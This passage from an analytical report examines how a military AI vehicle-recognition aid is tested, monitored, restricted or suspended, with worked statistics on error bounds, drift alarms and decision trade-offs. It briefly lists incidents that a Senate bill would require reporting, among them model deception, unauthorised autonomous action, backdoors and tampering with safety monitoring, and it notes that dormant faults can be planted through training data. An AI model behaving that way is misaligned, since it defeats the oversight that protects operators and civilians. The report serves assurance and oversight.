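If an eleventh flag in a town turned out to be wrong, the formula would need another term to give the probability of at most one error in 11 flags. The bound would then be the value of p at which (1 − p)^11 + 11p(1 − p)^10 equals 0.05, which is about 36%.

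| Test result | Errors observed | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 299 flags in open terrain | 0 | 0.997% |
| 10 flags in towns | 0 | 25.9% |
| 11 flags in towns | 1 | 36.4% |
| All 309 flags together | 0 | 0.965% |

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that 95% confidence in a bound means that software with a failure rate above it would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. The 26% bound is also not an estimate of the aid's true error rate in towns, which may be far below 1%. Ten flags make a very lenient test of a 1% limit, since an aid with a 5% error rate would get through them without a mistake about 60% of the time.

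One wrong flag in 11 would also be weak evidence that the aid exceeds its error limit. The observed error rate would be 9%, but an aid that was wrong exactly 1% of the time would still make at least one error in 11 flags about one time in ten. A single error of this kind would, however, widen the gap in the evidence that the aid meets its limit.

The pooled result in the last row of the table is not enough to pass the aid, because only 10 of the 309 flags came from towns. All 309 were correct, which puts the bound below 1%, but that bound applies to the average error rate across this mixture of flags. An average of 0.965% is compatible with no errors in open terrain and an error rate of nearly 30% in towns. If half the aid's flags now come from towns, its overall error rate could then be about 15%. More correct flags from open terrain would lower the pooled bound further without providing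 any information about towns. Pooling makes sense when there is good reason to think the error rate is the same in both settings, which is in doubt here.

The formula also gives the number of clean flags needed when greater risk calls for higher confidence. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the testers would need 459 clean flags to demonstrate the same 1% limit. Their 299 would demonstrate a limit of only about 1.5%. If an authority decided that a wrong flag was more dangerous in towns and set the stricter standard for them, even its evidence from open terrain could fall short of that standard.

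### Dependent trials, selective tests and a reacting enemy

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use, and the system stays the same. Military tests can easily violate all three assumptions.

Video frames are rarely independent. A drone that circles a parked truck may generate ten flags in a few seconds, and if the aid is right about the truck in one frame, it will very probably be right in the next. If the 299 flags came from only 30 vehicles, and the aid was always right or always wrong about a given vehicle, the testers had 30 trials and the bound would be 9.5%. Salako and Muhammad therefore count each decision by the software, not each camera sample, as one trial, and warn that even successive decisions may be linked.

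Salako and Zhao treat this dependence mathematically. Their model adds a second number, λ, which is the probability that one failure follows directly after another. The chance of n clean trials becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

When λ equals p, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. When λ is 1, every trial repeats the first, so 299 clean flags give the same bound as one, 95%. When λ is 0.9, runs of errors average ten and 299 clean flags give a bound of about 8.8%. Salako and Zhao conclude, from an analysis of a nuclear plant's protection system, that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". If a test of the recognition aid produces no errors, it gives no information about whether errors cluster. Testers therefore can't estimate λ from it, and an official has to ask how they chose the flags.

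Selective testing is harder to detect. Suppose testers checked 300 flags in open terrain and dropped one because they could not agree on what the vehicle was. If that flag was wrong, the bound would rise from just under 1% to about 1.6%, and the aid would miss its standard. The aid probably makes the most errors on flags that people also find hard to judge, so dropping them makes it look more accurate than it is. A supplier can also select among versions. An aid with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 299 flags. If the supplier tests ten such versions on fresh flags and submits whichever one passes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The official therefore needs to know about the tests that failed.

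No number of past trials can put an upper limit on the system's error rate if an enemy can adapt to raise it. *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, notes that adversarial conditions can undermine assurance arguments that rely on testing alone. Testers can hire people to try to fool the system, but the resulting limit covers only the tricks those people thought of.

Some newer systems change without enemy action or a software update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them. It argues that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, weaken all eight. One example is a system that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. It gives the relieving officer its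 own inferences along with the observations, without distinguishing them, and this accumulated memory affects what it does next. Current practice doesn't prompt anyone to retest the system, because neither the software nor its version number has changed.

The study does not cover the recognition aid, which identifies vehicles in video and keeps no such memory, so not all eight criticisms apply to it. But in June 2026 the Pentagon launched a programme called Agent Network, in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. For systems like these, a version number is a poor guide to whether the test evidence still applies.

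### How much earlier evidence may count

An engineer might object that the confidence bound for towns ignores most of what people know about the aid. It performed well in open terrain, a competent team built it, and similar products may have worked in towns before. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge. The assessor expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates before the test, then updates it with the test results. From the updated distribution, the assessor can calculate the probability that the aid meets its limit, which an official wants to know and the classical bound does not provide.

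When there are few tests, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so two assessors can see the same ten clean flags from towns and reach very different conclusions. If the first assessor starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the aid meets its limit in towns is 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10.5%. This may be too harsh, since it assumes at the outset that an error rate of 60% is as likely as one of 1%. If the second assessor carries over the open-terrain results in full, treating those 299 flags as if they had come from towns, the probability is about 95.6%, but this is equivalent to pooling the data.

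Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to let earlier evidence count without letting assessors claim more than they know. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, and the method finds the least favourable answer that any prior consistent with them could give. As an example of such a belief, Salako and Zhao mention 90% confidence that a system fails at most once in a thousand demands, partly because its developers had to meet a strict industrial safety standard. Suppose an assessor believed this about the recognition aid in towns. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief sits just above the 1% limit, and after n clean flags the probability that the aid meets the limit is at least

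0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

Ten clean flags give 90.8%, less than one percentage point above the 90% that the assessor started with. Reaching 95% would take 83 clean flags. An assessor who started at 50% would be at about 52% after ten clean flags and would need 326 to reach 95%, more than the classical method requires.

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether anyone is entitled to the 90%. There is a good case for counting engineering evidence, because tests alone can seldom demonstrate very low failure rates and it seems perverse to treat a carefully built system like a hastily built one. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry evidence over from before a software change to after it, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. But that assumption needs support, and moving an aid from fields to streets does not improve the aid. An assessor can also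 infer less from good development practice for a machine-learning model than for conventional software, because engineers cannot trace the model's behaviour back to its requirements in the same detail.

Officials cannot rely on one cautious prior for every system. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. Officials could reasonably ask assessors for the result with and without the earlier evidence. If the system passes only with that evidence, they should examine the grounds for the prior as closely as they would a test report.

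### Who checked the evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate data sets for training a model, testing it during development and verifying it afterwards. A separate team uses the verification data, which should be collected separately if possible and should include cases inside, at the edge of and outside the operating domain. This separation matters because developers who see a test result naturally adjust the model to improve it. After a few rounds, a good result on the same test mainly shows that they have fitted the model to that test.

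Someone also has to decide whether each flag was correct, and that person can be less independent than their formal role suggests. A tester who reviews the same grainy video with the aid's label already on the screen will tend to agree with the label. Salako and Muhammad want assessors to set the rule for determining the right answer in advance and apply it independently of the software's own score. They also point out that correctness is harder to judge when the system's output changes what happens next. If a car's safety monitor brakes and nothing goes wrong, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if a flag leads to a strike, the remains of the vehicle may be poor evidence of what it was.

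Salako and Muhammad show that logs which record a failure but not its type (false alarm or missed event) can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. If the recognition aid's log counted "errors" without separating civilian trucks flagged as military from military trucks the aid missed, it would be of little use in judging whether the aid meets a limit that covers only wrong flags.

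The British directive requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside suppliers as in systems built in-house, and states that teams may need extra assurance capabilities to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence. People to do this work may be hard to find. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* summarises a study by two British research centres, based on interviews and focus groups, which found that several factors limit both supply of and demand for AI assurance services. An authority that cannot find an independent checker should at least record that nobody outside the programme has checked the evidence.

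### Assurance cases and the doubts that defeat them

Test results support a claim only if there are reasons to think the tests resemble the actual use. An assurance case is a document that sets out those reasons. It contains claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence for those claims, and an argument connecting the two. The UK government's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* similarly describes assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it in a logical argument.

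For the recognition aid, the main claim might be that no more than 1% of flags are wrong in its present use, and the evidence would be the 299 clean flags. That evidence supports the main claim only if several supporting claims also hold: the testers examined the version now in service, the flags were independent, someone reliably established what each vehicle was, and the test conditions match the conditions of use.

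Engineers call a doubt that undermines part of such an argument a defeater. When the unit moves into towns, the supporting claim about matching conditions becomes false. The test results are still accurate, and none of the 299 flags has turned out to be wrong, but together they no longer support the main claim. Narrowing the main claim to open terrain or collecting enough evidence from towns would repair the argument, but collecting another 1,000 flags in open terrain would not.

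Richard and colleagues think this connecting argument is the weak point for AI agents. They worry that a programme can satisfy every process requirement with test evidence that does not justify any inference about the system in the field. They are more hopeful about narrower claims, such as those about a bounded set of missions. They also propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making a named owner responsible for any remaining uncertainty. For the recognition aid, evidence could expire when the unit moves to different terrain.

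*LLMs as Judges* (2025) sets out criteria that human reviewers use to examine these arguments. Reviewers check whether they can identify each claim and its evidence, whether the argument is complete and unambiguous, and whether the premises together are convincing enough to support the conclusion. They also look for circular reasoning. A case for the recognition aid would be circular if it cited months of complaint-free use in towns as evidence of accuracy, but the analysts had not complained because they assumed the aid was accurate.

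Researchers disagree about how to express confidence in an argument once somebody has raised doubts about it. One method counts how many doubts have been resolved. If reviewers have listed six and resolved five, the score is 5|6. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this score does not define how much confidence grows with each resolved doubt, and that other researchers have described its limitations. An obvious one is that the score treats all doubts alike. A team could add ten trivial doubts about the aid, resolve them all and report 15|16, with the question of towns still open. *Certus* (2025) presents a language for calculating confidence in which a doubt, called a defeater, lowers confidence in the claim above it. The language describes degrees of confidence with fuzzy sets, which suit vague terms such as "very high".

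Assurance 2.0, a framework by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has assessors look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and deal with each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to a claim that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. Assessors must refute the doubt about this claim, mitigate it, or accept it openly as a residual risk. The paper acknowledges that significant doubt might well remain in practice, but assumes for the example that the doubt is minor. Real assessors would have to justify that assumption and set the thresholds, which the framework leaves to them.

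Assurance 2.0 seems more useful than a single score for deciding whether to suspend a system. An official would learn very little about what to do from an overall confidence of 85% in the recognition aid. With an open doubt about its use in towns, the official can see which evidence is missing, and either obtains it or accepts the risk in writing.

British officials have a directive, JSP 936, that calls for arguments of this kind, but they have few settled methods for judging them. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) reviews the directive's requirements and groups the difficulties of applying them into eight areas. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow regard the directive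 as a foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. Their study interprets the text of the requirements, so it shows where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

In 2026, after the directive came out, the Defence AI Centre published a handbook to help practitioners. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it is organised around the life of a system because risks and obligations change over time. Under the directive, vague requirements, excessive complexity and unpredictable behaviour create "assurance risk", and an argument may never become good enough. Where this risk is too great, the ministry must not adopt AI at all.

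### What numbers cannot settle

A low error rate does not make a strike lawful. Under Additional Protocol I, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An analyst who ignores an available second camera may fail in this duty even if the aid is right 99.9% of the time. A unit that uses flags only as a prompt to look, and identifies every vehicle by other means, might act lawfully even with an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with the British one for "appropriate human oversight", and a count of correct flags does not measure whether a person exercised either.

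Testing is also largely impractical for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophic error happens at most once in a million flags, testers would need about three million flags without one. At 1,000 flags a day, that would take more than eight years, and both the aid and the enemy would have changed long before then. Salako and Muhammad cite the same objection to proving the safety of self-driving cars by road tests alone. An error rate also counts every mistake equally, whether the aid has flagged an abandoned tractor or an ambulance with patients in it. For the worst errors, officials have to rely on limits on what the system can do and on judgements about how much harm is tolerable.

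The 1% limit applies to the aid, but the harm depends on what analysts do with its flags. If 1% of the aid's flags are wrong, analysts receive about ten wrong flags per thousand. Suppose they catch nine of those ten during trials, so that one gets through. If they catch only three after months of routine, seven get through, and a test of the aid alone would show no change. Richard and colleagues review research suggesting that as a system becomes more reliable in routine operation, people pay less attention to it and are less ready to step in when it fails.

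The UK Ministry of Defence recommends identifying what other sources of information an operator has, to show how much influence the AI's advice may carry. In a town where drone video is the only source, an analyst may have little basis for disagreeing with a flag. The rate at which analysts accept flags doesn't show whether they are checking them, because it rises both when the AI is good and when approval has become a habit. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject a recommendation, and why. If rejections are very rare, these records are still ambiguous unless testers insert flags they know to be wrong and see whether anyone objects.

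## Events that should reopen an authorisation

A trigger is an event or measurement, agreed in advance, that requires officials to review the authorisation or units to stop using the system. Officials seldom re-examine the evidence for a system unless something prompts them to. When the analysts' unit moved into towns, nothing required anyone to compare the recognition aid's new surroundings with those it had been tested in.

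Some events start a review with a set deadline, and the system stays in use while officials re-examine the evidence. Others restrict the system, without a new order, to the conditions its evidence still covers. The most serious events stop its use immediately, until an official decides whether to suspend it. The right response depends mainly on how much of the old evidence still applies after the event and how much harm the next error could do.

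### Why triggers should be fixed before deployment

When a wrong flag leads to a strike, the people who decide whether the error matters have usually approved the aid, need it, or both, and they can nearly always find a reason to treat the error as a one-off. Before deployment, they don't know which events they will have to explain, so they are more likely to agree on how many errors would be too many. There is also a practical reason to set the criteria early, since nobody can compare live video with test video unless the testers recorded what the test video was like.

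CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that British contracts state in advance what prompts a decision to retrain a model and who makes that decision. It argues that case-by-case judgement invites delay and inconsistency. Its suggested triggers include signs of drift, incident reports from operators, and significant changes in the operating environment. These triggers only determine when to consider retraining, so an authorisation also has to specify what units may do with the old model in the meantime.

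No list of triggers covers every event, and a badly chosen trigger could stop a useful system over something minor. Officials therefore need the power to reopen an authorisation for unlisted reasons and to amend the list, but they should not be able to delete a trigger once an event has met it.

### Incidents and near misses

If an analyst passes on a wrong flag and a strike hits a civilian's truck, use of the aid should stop immediately because nobody yet knows the cause. If a bad update caused the error, every unit with that version has the same fault. The stop can end quickly for other units if investigators trace the error to something local, such as a damaged camera. The error alone is little evidence that the aid exceeds its 1% limit, because an aid that exactly meets the limit still produces about ten wrong flags per thousand.

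A near miss, such as when the system flags an ambulance as a target and an analyst rejects the flag just in time, should start a review. It reveals a weakness in the system, but also shows that the analyst's check worked. If every near miss led to suspension, analysts who rely on the system would soon report fewer of them. Several near misses of the same kind are a reason to restrict the system, for instance by barring its use near hospitals.

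A lack of error reports can be a warning. If a unit receives 1,000 flags a week and 1% are wrong, it receives about 40 wrong flags in four weeks. If analysts report no errors in that time, either the aid is much better than its standard requires or the analysts have stopped catching or reporting its errors, and officials should find out which.

### Changes to the system, its use and the enemy

After a model update, the 299 clean flags are evidence only about a version that the unit no longer runs. By default, the unit should use only the tested version until the new one has passed its own tests. If a supplier hosts the model and has already replaced the tested version, the unit should stop using the system. New training data counts as an update even if the code has not changed.

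The Department of Defense directive requires tests of any change made after initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Each new operating state needs tailored tests, and a change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The rules about states suit a weapon with distinct states, such as searching, tracking and firing. They fit retraining less well, because a retrained aid can start flagging buses without gaining a new state.

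When a system is moved to a new theatre or task, the existing evidence covers only the old conditions, so use should automatically be restricted to those conditions. This trigger would have kept the aid out of towns, provided that the unit had to report its move, and analysts could still have used it in open terrain. A new task can matter as much as a new place. If a unit first uses flags to count vehicles and later to nominate targets, each error has worse consequences, even though the video and software are the same. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a new ethical risk assessment when material changes in a project's scope or outputs suggest a different level of risk. Staff must also re-examine how people control the system and who answers for it when the context of use changes.

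New enemy countermeasures weaken the evidence to different degrees, depending on what they do. Nets over tanks make the aid miss vehicles, and the limit on wrong flags doesn't cover misses. Decoys produce wrong flags, so the earlier error rate no longer predicts the current one. The first confirmed sighting of a countermeasure should start an urgent review, but use of the aid should be restricted only in the area where the enemy uses the countermeasure, so that a single decoy cannot shut down the aid everywhere.

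### Lost logs, suppliers' disclosures and passed review dates

An authorisation should be reopened when a unit loses its logs or its monitoring, because the old test results remain sound but nobody can tell whether they still apply. Connections fail often in war, so an immediate stop would be excessive. It would be more reasonable to restrict the system to well-tested conditions for a fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, and stop it if monitoring has not resumed by then. If lost logs had no consequences, a unit could avoid most of the other triggers by neglecting its logs.

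The response to a supplier's disclosure should depend on its content. If the supplier warns that the aid does badly at dusk, its use should be restricted to daylight. If the supplier discloses evidence that someone has tampered with the training data, use should stop immediately, because an attacker can design a fault that stays dormant until a particular pattern appears, and 299 clean flags cannot rule out such a fault.

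Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill lists the "covered incidents" that makers of designated frontier models would have to report:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or unauthorised access to them
- attempts by foreign adversaries to obtain sensitive information about a model or to influence it
- a compromise of the supply chain that could affect the model's reliability or security
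- tampering with training data, safety filters, monitoring or updates
- discovery of a serious vulnerability or backdoor
- concerning behaviour that the department did not know about, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action
- any other incident for which the defence secretary decides that timely notice is necessary.

These incidents affect the evidence in different ways. Theft of the weights does not change the model's accuracy, though the thief can study the model for weaknesses and build countermeasures. Tampering can invalidate every earlier test. The bill does not link any incident to a restriction or a stop. It requires the secretary to pass reports to the contracting officer and to several technology, purchasing and security offices. The operational test office and the commanders who use the model receive reports only if the secretary adds them, so the people best placed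 to stop using a compromised model could be among the last to hear about it.

A review date should start a review because small, unreported changes will have had time to add up by then. If officials have not finished the review after a grace period of perhaps 30 days, the system should automatically be restricted to the conditions in which it has been best tested. An immediate stop would penalise the unit for an office's delay, but a date with no consequences would soon become a formality.

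An expiry date is stricter than a review date and suits systems approved early on limited evidence. Hegseth's counter-drone memo, for example, requires officials to use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals when testing indicates a low or manageable risk, according to a Pentagon announcement reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

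### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or in the accuracy of its outputs. Unlike an update or a move, it has no obvious starting point, so someone has to measure it.

The quicker method compares live inputs with test inputs. Testers measure features of the test video, such as brightness, drone altitude and the number of vehicles per frame, and software checks whether live video has a similar distribution. If test frames contained five vehicles on average and live frames contain 40, the unit has probably left the tested conditions. The software can detect this on the first day, before anyone has checked a flag. But the method also reacts to harmless changes, such as snow that the aid handles well, and misses harmful ones that the chosen features don't capture, such as a new paint scheme. A shift in the inputs should therefore trigger a review, and inputs outside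 the whole range that testers covered should trigger an automatic restriction.

Schiff's U.S. Senate bill includes a related requirement that systems give operators real-time or near-real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data they rely on. An analyst warned of poor or insufficient data would know to be careful but would not have to stop.

The slower method is to check outputs. Each week, someone independent of the unit takes a random sample of flags and establishes by other means what each vehicle was. This takes much more work, but it measures the error rate on which the authority set a limit. When the number of errors reaches an agreed alarm limit, restrictions on the aid should take effect automatically, such as a requirement for a second source for every flag. If the next sample confirms the rise, use should stop.

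Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose the unit receives 1,000 flags a week and checkers examine 100 of them. If the aid's error rate is exactly at its 1% limit, they find one error a week on average, but by chance they sometimes find several. If the error rate has risen to 3%, they find three on average, but sometimes only one. The average wait for an alarm, in weeks, is one divided by the chance that a week's sample reaches the alarm limit.

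| Errors in 100 flags that set off the alarm | Average time between false alarms (1% wrong) | Average time to detect the rise (3% wrong) | Wrong flags the unit receives in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 3.8 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 37 |
| 3 or more | 12.6 weeks | 1.7 weeks | 52 |
| 4 or more | 54 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 85 |
| 5 or more | 291 weeks | 5.5 weeks | 165 |

A limit of two would cause about one false alarm a month, and the unit would probably learn to ignore the alarms. A limit of five would almost never cause a false alarm, but the unit would receive about 165 wrong flags before anyone noticed the rise. Four seems reasonable if the alarm only leads to a restriction. Where flags often lead to strikes, three may be better, though it would cause about four false alarms a year.

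Checking more flags improves both figures. With 300 flags a week and an alarm at eight errors, false alarms would occur about once every 87 weeks, and checkers would detect the rise to 3% in about 1.5 weeks. Like the confidence bounds, all these figures assume that the flags are independent.

Weekly limits are slow to catch small changes. If the error rate rose only to 1.5%, an alarm set at four errors in 100 would take nearly 16 weeks on average to go off. A cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of excess errors from week to week, detects such a rise sooner.

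### What the rules require, and what happens in practice

The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to monitor a system's environment and performance as often as the context requires. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should also check its output, and this check could include the sampling described above. But the directive does not set an alarm limit or specify how much drift should prompt a review.

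The US Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials, before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, to verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Monitoring inputs and use as well as the environment is helpful because a weapon can receive new inputs or be given a new task without leaving its approved area. Weapons exempt from the senior review don't get this check, but the directive still requires monitoring for changes that call for more testing.

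Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would require continuous monitoring "to the greatest extent possible" to identify changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. A legal review matters because a new environment can change whether a use is lawful as well as how accurate the system is. However, this requirement would not apply to the recognition aid. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would make logging and continuous monitoring conditions for approving any high-consequence use, which probably includes the recognition aid. Neither bill settles whether a unit may keep using a system while it waits for tests that monitoring has shown to be necessary.

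There is little public evidence on how well armed forces monitor their AI. CSIS finds that the British monitoring duty does not yet translate into concrete contract terms, and warns that without dedicated funding, monitoring comes to depend on goodwill. The defence ministry's AI Model Arena tests models before purchase under realistic and adversarial conditions, but according to the same brief, its results have no defined route into monitoring after deployment. The people who monitor a model in service may therefore lack the baseline they need to detect drift. In the American audit survey, too, some officials were unsure whether anyone would monitor their projects. These findings concern monitoring arrangements and don't show how often systems have drifted unnoticed.

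Incident reporting is even harder to assess, because neither government appears to publish a count of incidents involving military AI. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, like the Senate committee's draft defence bill, would create a central repository of incidents and failures. Twice a year, the secretary would have to give Congress a detailed account of critical incidents, including those that killed or injured civilians. A repository would let officials notice if three units each reported the same odd flag. It would not include errors that nobody recognised, so it cannot replace checks on random samples.

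### Systems that change with every encounter

These triggers depend on a system staying the same long enough for someone to test it. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) describes "cognitive" electronic warfare systems that do not. They classify signals they have never met, choose a response, and adjust after each encounter, so the way they judge threats can change by the hour. Traditional equipment instead matches enemy signals against a stored library, applies a programmed response, and is often updated quarterly.

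If every change required a full retest, a system that learns in the field would never be in service. For example, a jammer that changed every hour and needed 299 trials per version would need 7,176 trials a day. The article mainly criticises Australia's requirement that the relationship between an AI system's inputs and outputs be traceable, which it describes as unachievable for such a system. It argues that accountability should depend on how rigorously people test and supervise the system, as a soldier's accountability depends on acting reasonably.

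The author has a commercial interest in looser rules because their company works on such systems, but the practical point is sound. A jammer's direct effect is also usually reversible, and the Department of Defense directive already exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel from its senior review, though they must still be tested, including after changes. The comparison with soldiers is weaker because software can copy a bad adjustment to a whole fleet, while a soldier's bad habit does not spread to every other soldier overnight. The Strategist also acknowledges that a jammer can disrupt civilian communications. If that delays an ambulance, the harm may not be reversible.

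The authority could meet the objection by approving limits on change in advance. For a jammer, it could let the learning software change its signal patterns, timing and choice of target signals, but fix the maximum power, the permitted frequencies, the area, and how long it may transmit without an operator's consent. A separate component that does not learn would enforce those limits. Testers could examine this component thoroughly once, without retesting it each time the learning software changed.

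The UK Ministry of Defence directive allows for systems that will change in use, and asks planners to set out how staff will control the changes and maintain confidence in the system. CSIS proposes a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating domain. New domains, new architectures and changes in risk would still need full requalification. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates faster than a full qualification cycle allows. American medical-device law already lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with a device. If the regulator approves the plan, changes that follow it need no new application.

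Limits of this kind work well when the possible harm depends on a few quantities, such as power and frequency, that a simple device can measure and restrict. They do not work for the recognition aid, because no simple device can tell a wrong flag from a correct one. If one could, the unit would use it to identify the vehicles. A limit could confine the aid to open terrain but could not keep it accurate there. An aid of this kind should learn only away from operations, and engineers should freeze each new version and test it before release.

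Advance approval has other weaknesses, even for a jammer. Small permitted changes can add up. If each update raised an aid's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, too little for a quick test to detect, ten updates could take it from 0.5% to 1.5%. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one the authority approved as well as the previous one. Retraining can also make a system lose skills it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting, so even a routine update needs at least an automated test of those skills.

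A jammer can also stop working while staying within every limit. An enemy who knows that it learns from encounters could feed it misleading signals until it ignored real drones. Monitoring therefore has to check whether the jammer still stops drones, and operators need a way to return it to the last tested version. A permitted frequency may also have harmful uses that nobody foresaw, so listing the frequencies the jammer may use is safer than listing the ones it may not.

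For a system approved in this way, the triggers would apply to its limits and performance, since a change of version no longer means much. If the jammer transmitted outside its limits, use should stop immediately, because the component meant to prevent this has failed. If the component blocked a forbidden transmission, that would count as a near miss and start a review, because the learning software's behaviour had gone beyond what the authority approved.

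## Choosing between continued use, restriction and suspension

Once a trigger has reopened an authorisation, officials have to decide what units may do with the system until better evidence arrives. The American, British and Australian rules leave this choice largely to their judgement. Every option does some harm, even over a few weeks. If units keep using the recognition aid, some of its wrong flags will get past the analysts, but without it the analysts will search the video by eye and make mistakes of their own.

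### What the choice depends on

The choice should depend mostly on how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much evidence is missing, how good the fallback is, how long it would take to learn more, and whether officials can enforce a restriction.

A unit can tolerate weaker evidence for an AI system when the harm from its errors can be reversed. If a supply-planning model sends spare tyres to the wrong depot, a lorry can fetch them back, but nobody can undo a strike on a family's truck. Whether the harm is reversible can depend on how a unit uses the software. A unit that uses the recognition aid to count vehicles for a weekly report can therefore tolerate a gap in the evidence that would be unacceptable in a unit using it to choose targets.

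The size of the gap in the evidence depends on the number of relevant trials and on how much the new use differs from the tested one. Ten flags with no errors are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 26%. That uncertainty would matter less if the unit had moved from one stretch of farmland to another, because engineers would have good reason to expect similar results, but it has moved into towns, where they have no such reason.

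When armed forces suspend an AI system, its task still has to be done. The fallback method that replaces it also has an error rate, which they may never have measured. A unit with six rested analysts and a second camera can manage without an AI aid for a month. An air base is in a much worse position if it loses an interceptor that is its only defence against small drones.

The time needed to gather more evidence affects every option. If testers can check enough flags within a week, suspending the system means going without it for a week. If they need a year, suspension is nearly a withdrawal, while continued use means a year of errors that nobody has measured.

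Restriction is the right choice when officials can separate the doubtful uses from the rest, and suspension is the right choice when they cannot. Officials can restrict the recognition aid when the doubt is about towns, because a map shows where the towns are. If someone may have tampered with the training data, however, the fault could appear anywhere. If the aid has made a serious, unexplained error, officials cannot tell which uses are still safe. Some doubts have a clear boundary that no one can apply in practice. For example, an order to ignore the aid's flags on "unusual vehicles" would be useless, because analysts would have to identify each vehicle before they knew whether they could rely on the aid to identify it.

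### The recognition aid over 30 days

Suppose the unit expects the aid to raise 900 flags over the next 30 days, 600 in open terrain and 300 in towns. In open terrain, 0.5% of flags are wrong. In towns the rate is either 0.5% or 10%, and before any testing there, officials think the two are equally likely. Analysts catch 80% of wrong flags. Someone acts on the other 20%, and these count as harmful errors. Without the aid, analysts make 0.3 harmful errors for every 100 flags the aid would have raised.

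The aid causes 0.1 harmful errors per 100 flags at the good rate, a third as many as the fallback, and 2 at the bad rate, nearly seven times as many as the fallback. The decision about towns therefore depends on how likely the bad rate is.

The ten clean flags from towns help to answer this. At the bad rate, ten correct flags in a row have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%. At the good rate the probability is 0.995^10, or about 95%. Starting from even odds, the chance of the bad rate is now

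(0.5 × 0.349) / (0.5 × 0.349 + 0.5 × 0.951) = 27%

The expected error rate in towns is the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities: 0.27 × 10% + 0.73 × 0.5%, or about 3%. About nine of the 300 flags would then be wrong, and analysts would miss 1.8 of them. In open terrain, 600 × 0.5% gives three wrong flags, of which analysts would miss 0.6. Continued use would therefore cause 2.4 harmful errors on average, while suspension would cause 900 × 0.3%, or 2.7. If officials restrict the aid to open terrain, it would still cause 0.6 errors there, and the fallback would add 300 × 0.3%, or 0.9, in towns, for a total of 1.5.

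If an eleventh flag in a town proves wrong, the chance that the aid has the bad rate rises from 27% to 88%, because a wrong flag is 20 times as likely at the bad rate as at the good one. The aid would then cause 5.3 harmful errors in towns on average.

| Decision | Harmful errors in open terrain | Harmful errors in towns | Total | Total if an eleventh flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued use | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
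| Restriction to open terrain | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Suspension | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Restriction is the best of the three options both after ten clean flags and after the wrong flag. After ten clean flags, suspension is the worst, because it also removes the aid from open terrain, where the aid does better than people. On these numbers, an official who then suspended the aid everywhere out of caution would slightly increase the expected number of harmful errors. After the wrong flag, continued use is the worst option by a wide margin.

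### How much rests on the assumptions

The even starting odds are a guess. A developer might put the chance of the bad rate in towns at 10% before testing, while a sceptical tester might put it at 75%. The totals for restriction (1.5) and suspension (2.7) stay the same whatever the odds, because neither involves using the aid in towns. Only the total for continued use changes:

| Chance of the bad rate before testing | Chance after ten clean flags | Harmful errors under continued use | Chance if an eleventh flag is wrong | Harmful errors under continued use |
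|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.1 | 45% | 3.5 |
| 25% | 11% | 1.5 | 71% | 4.9 |
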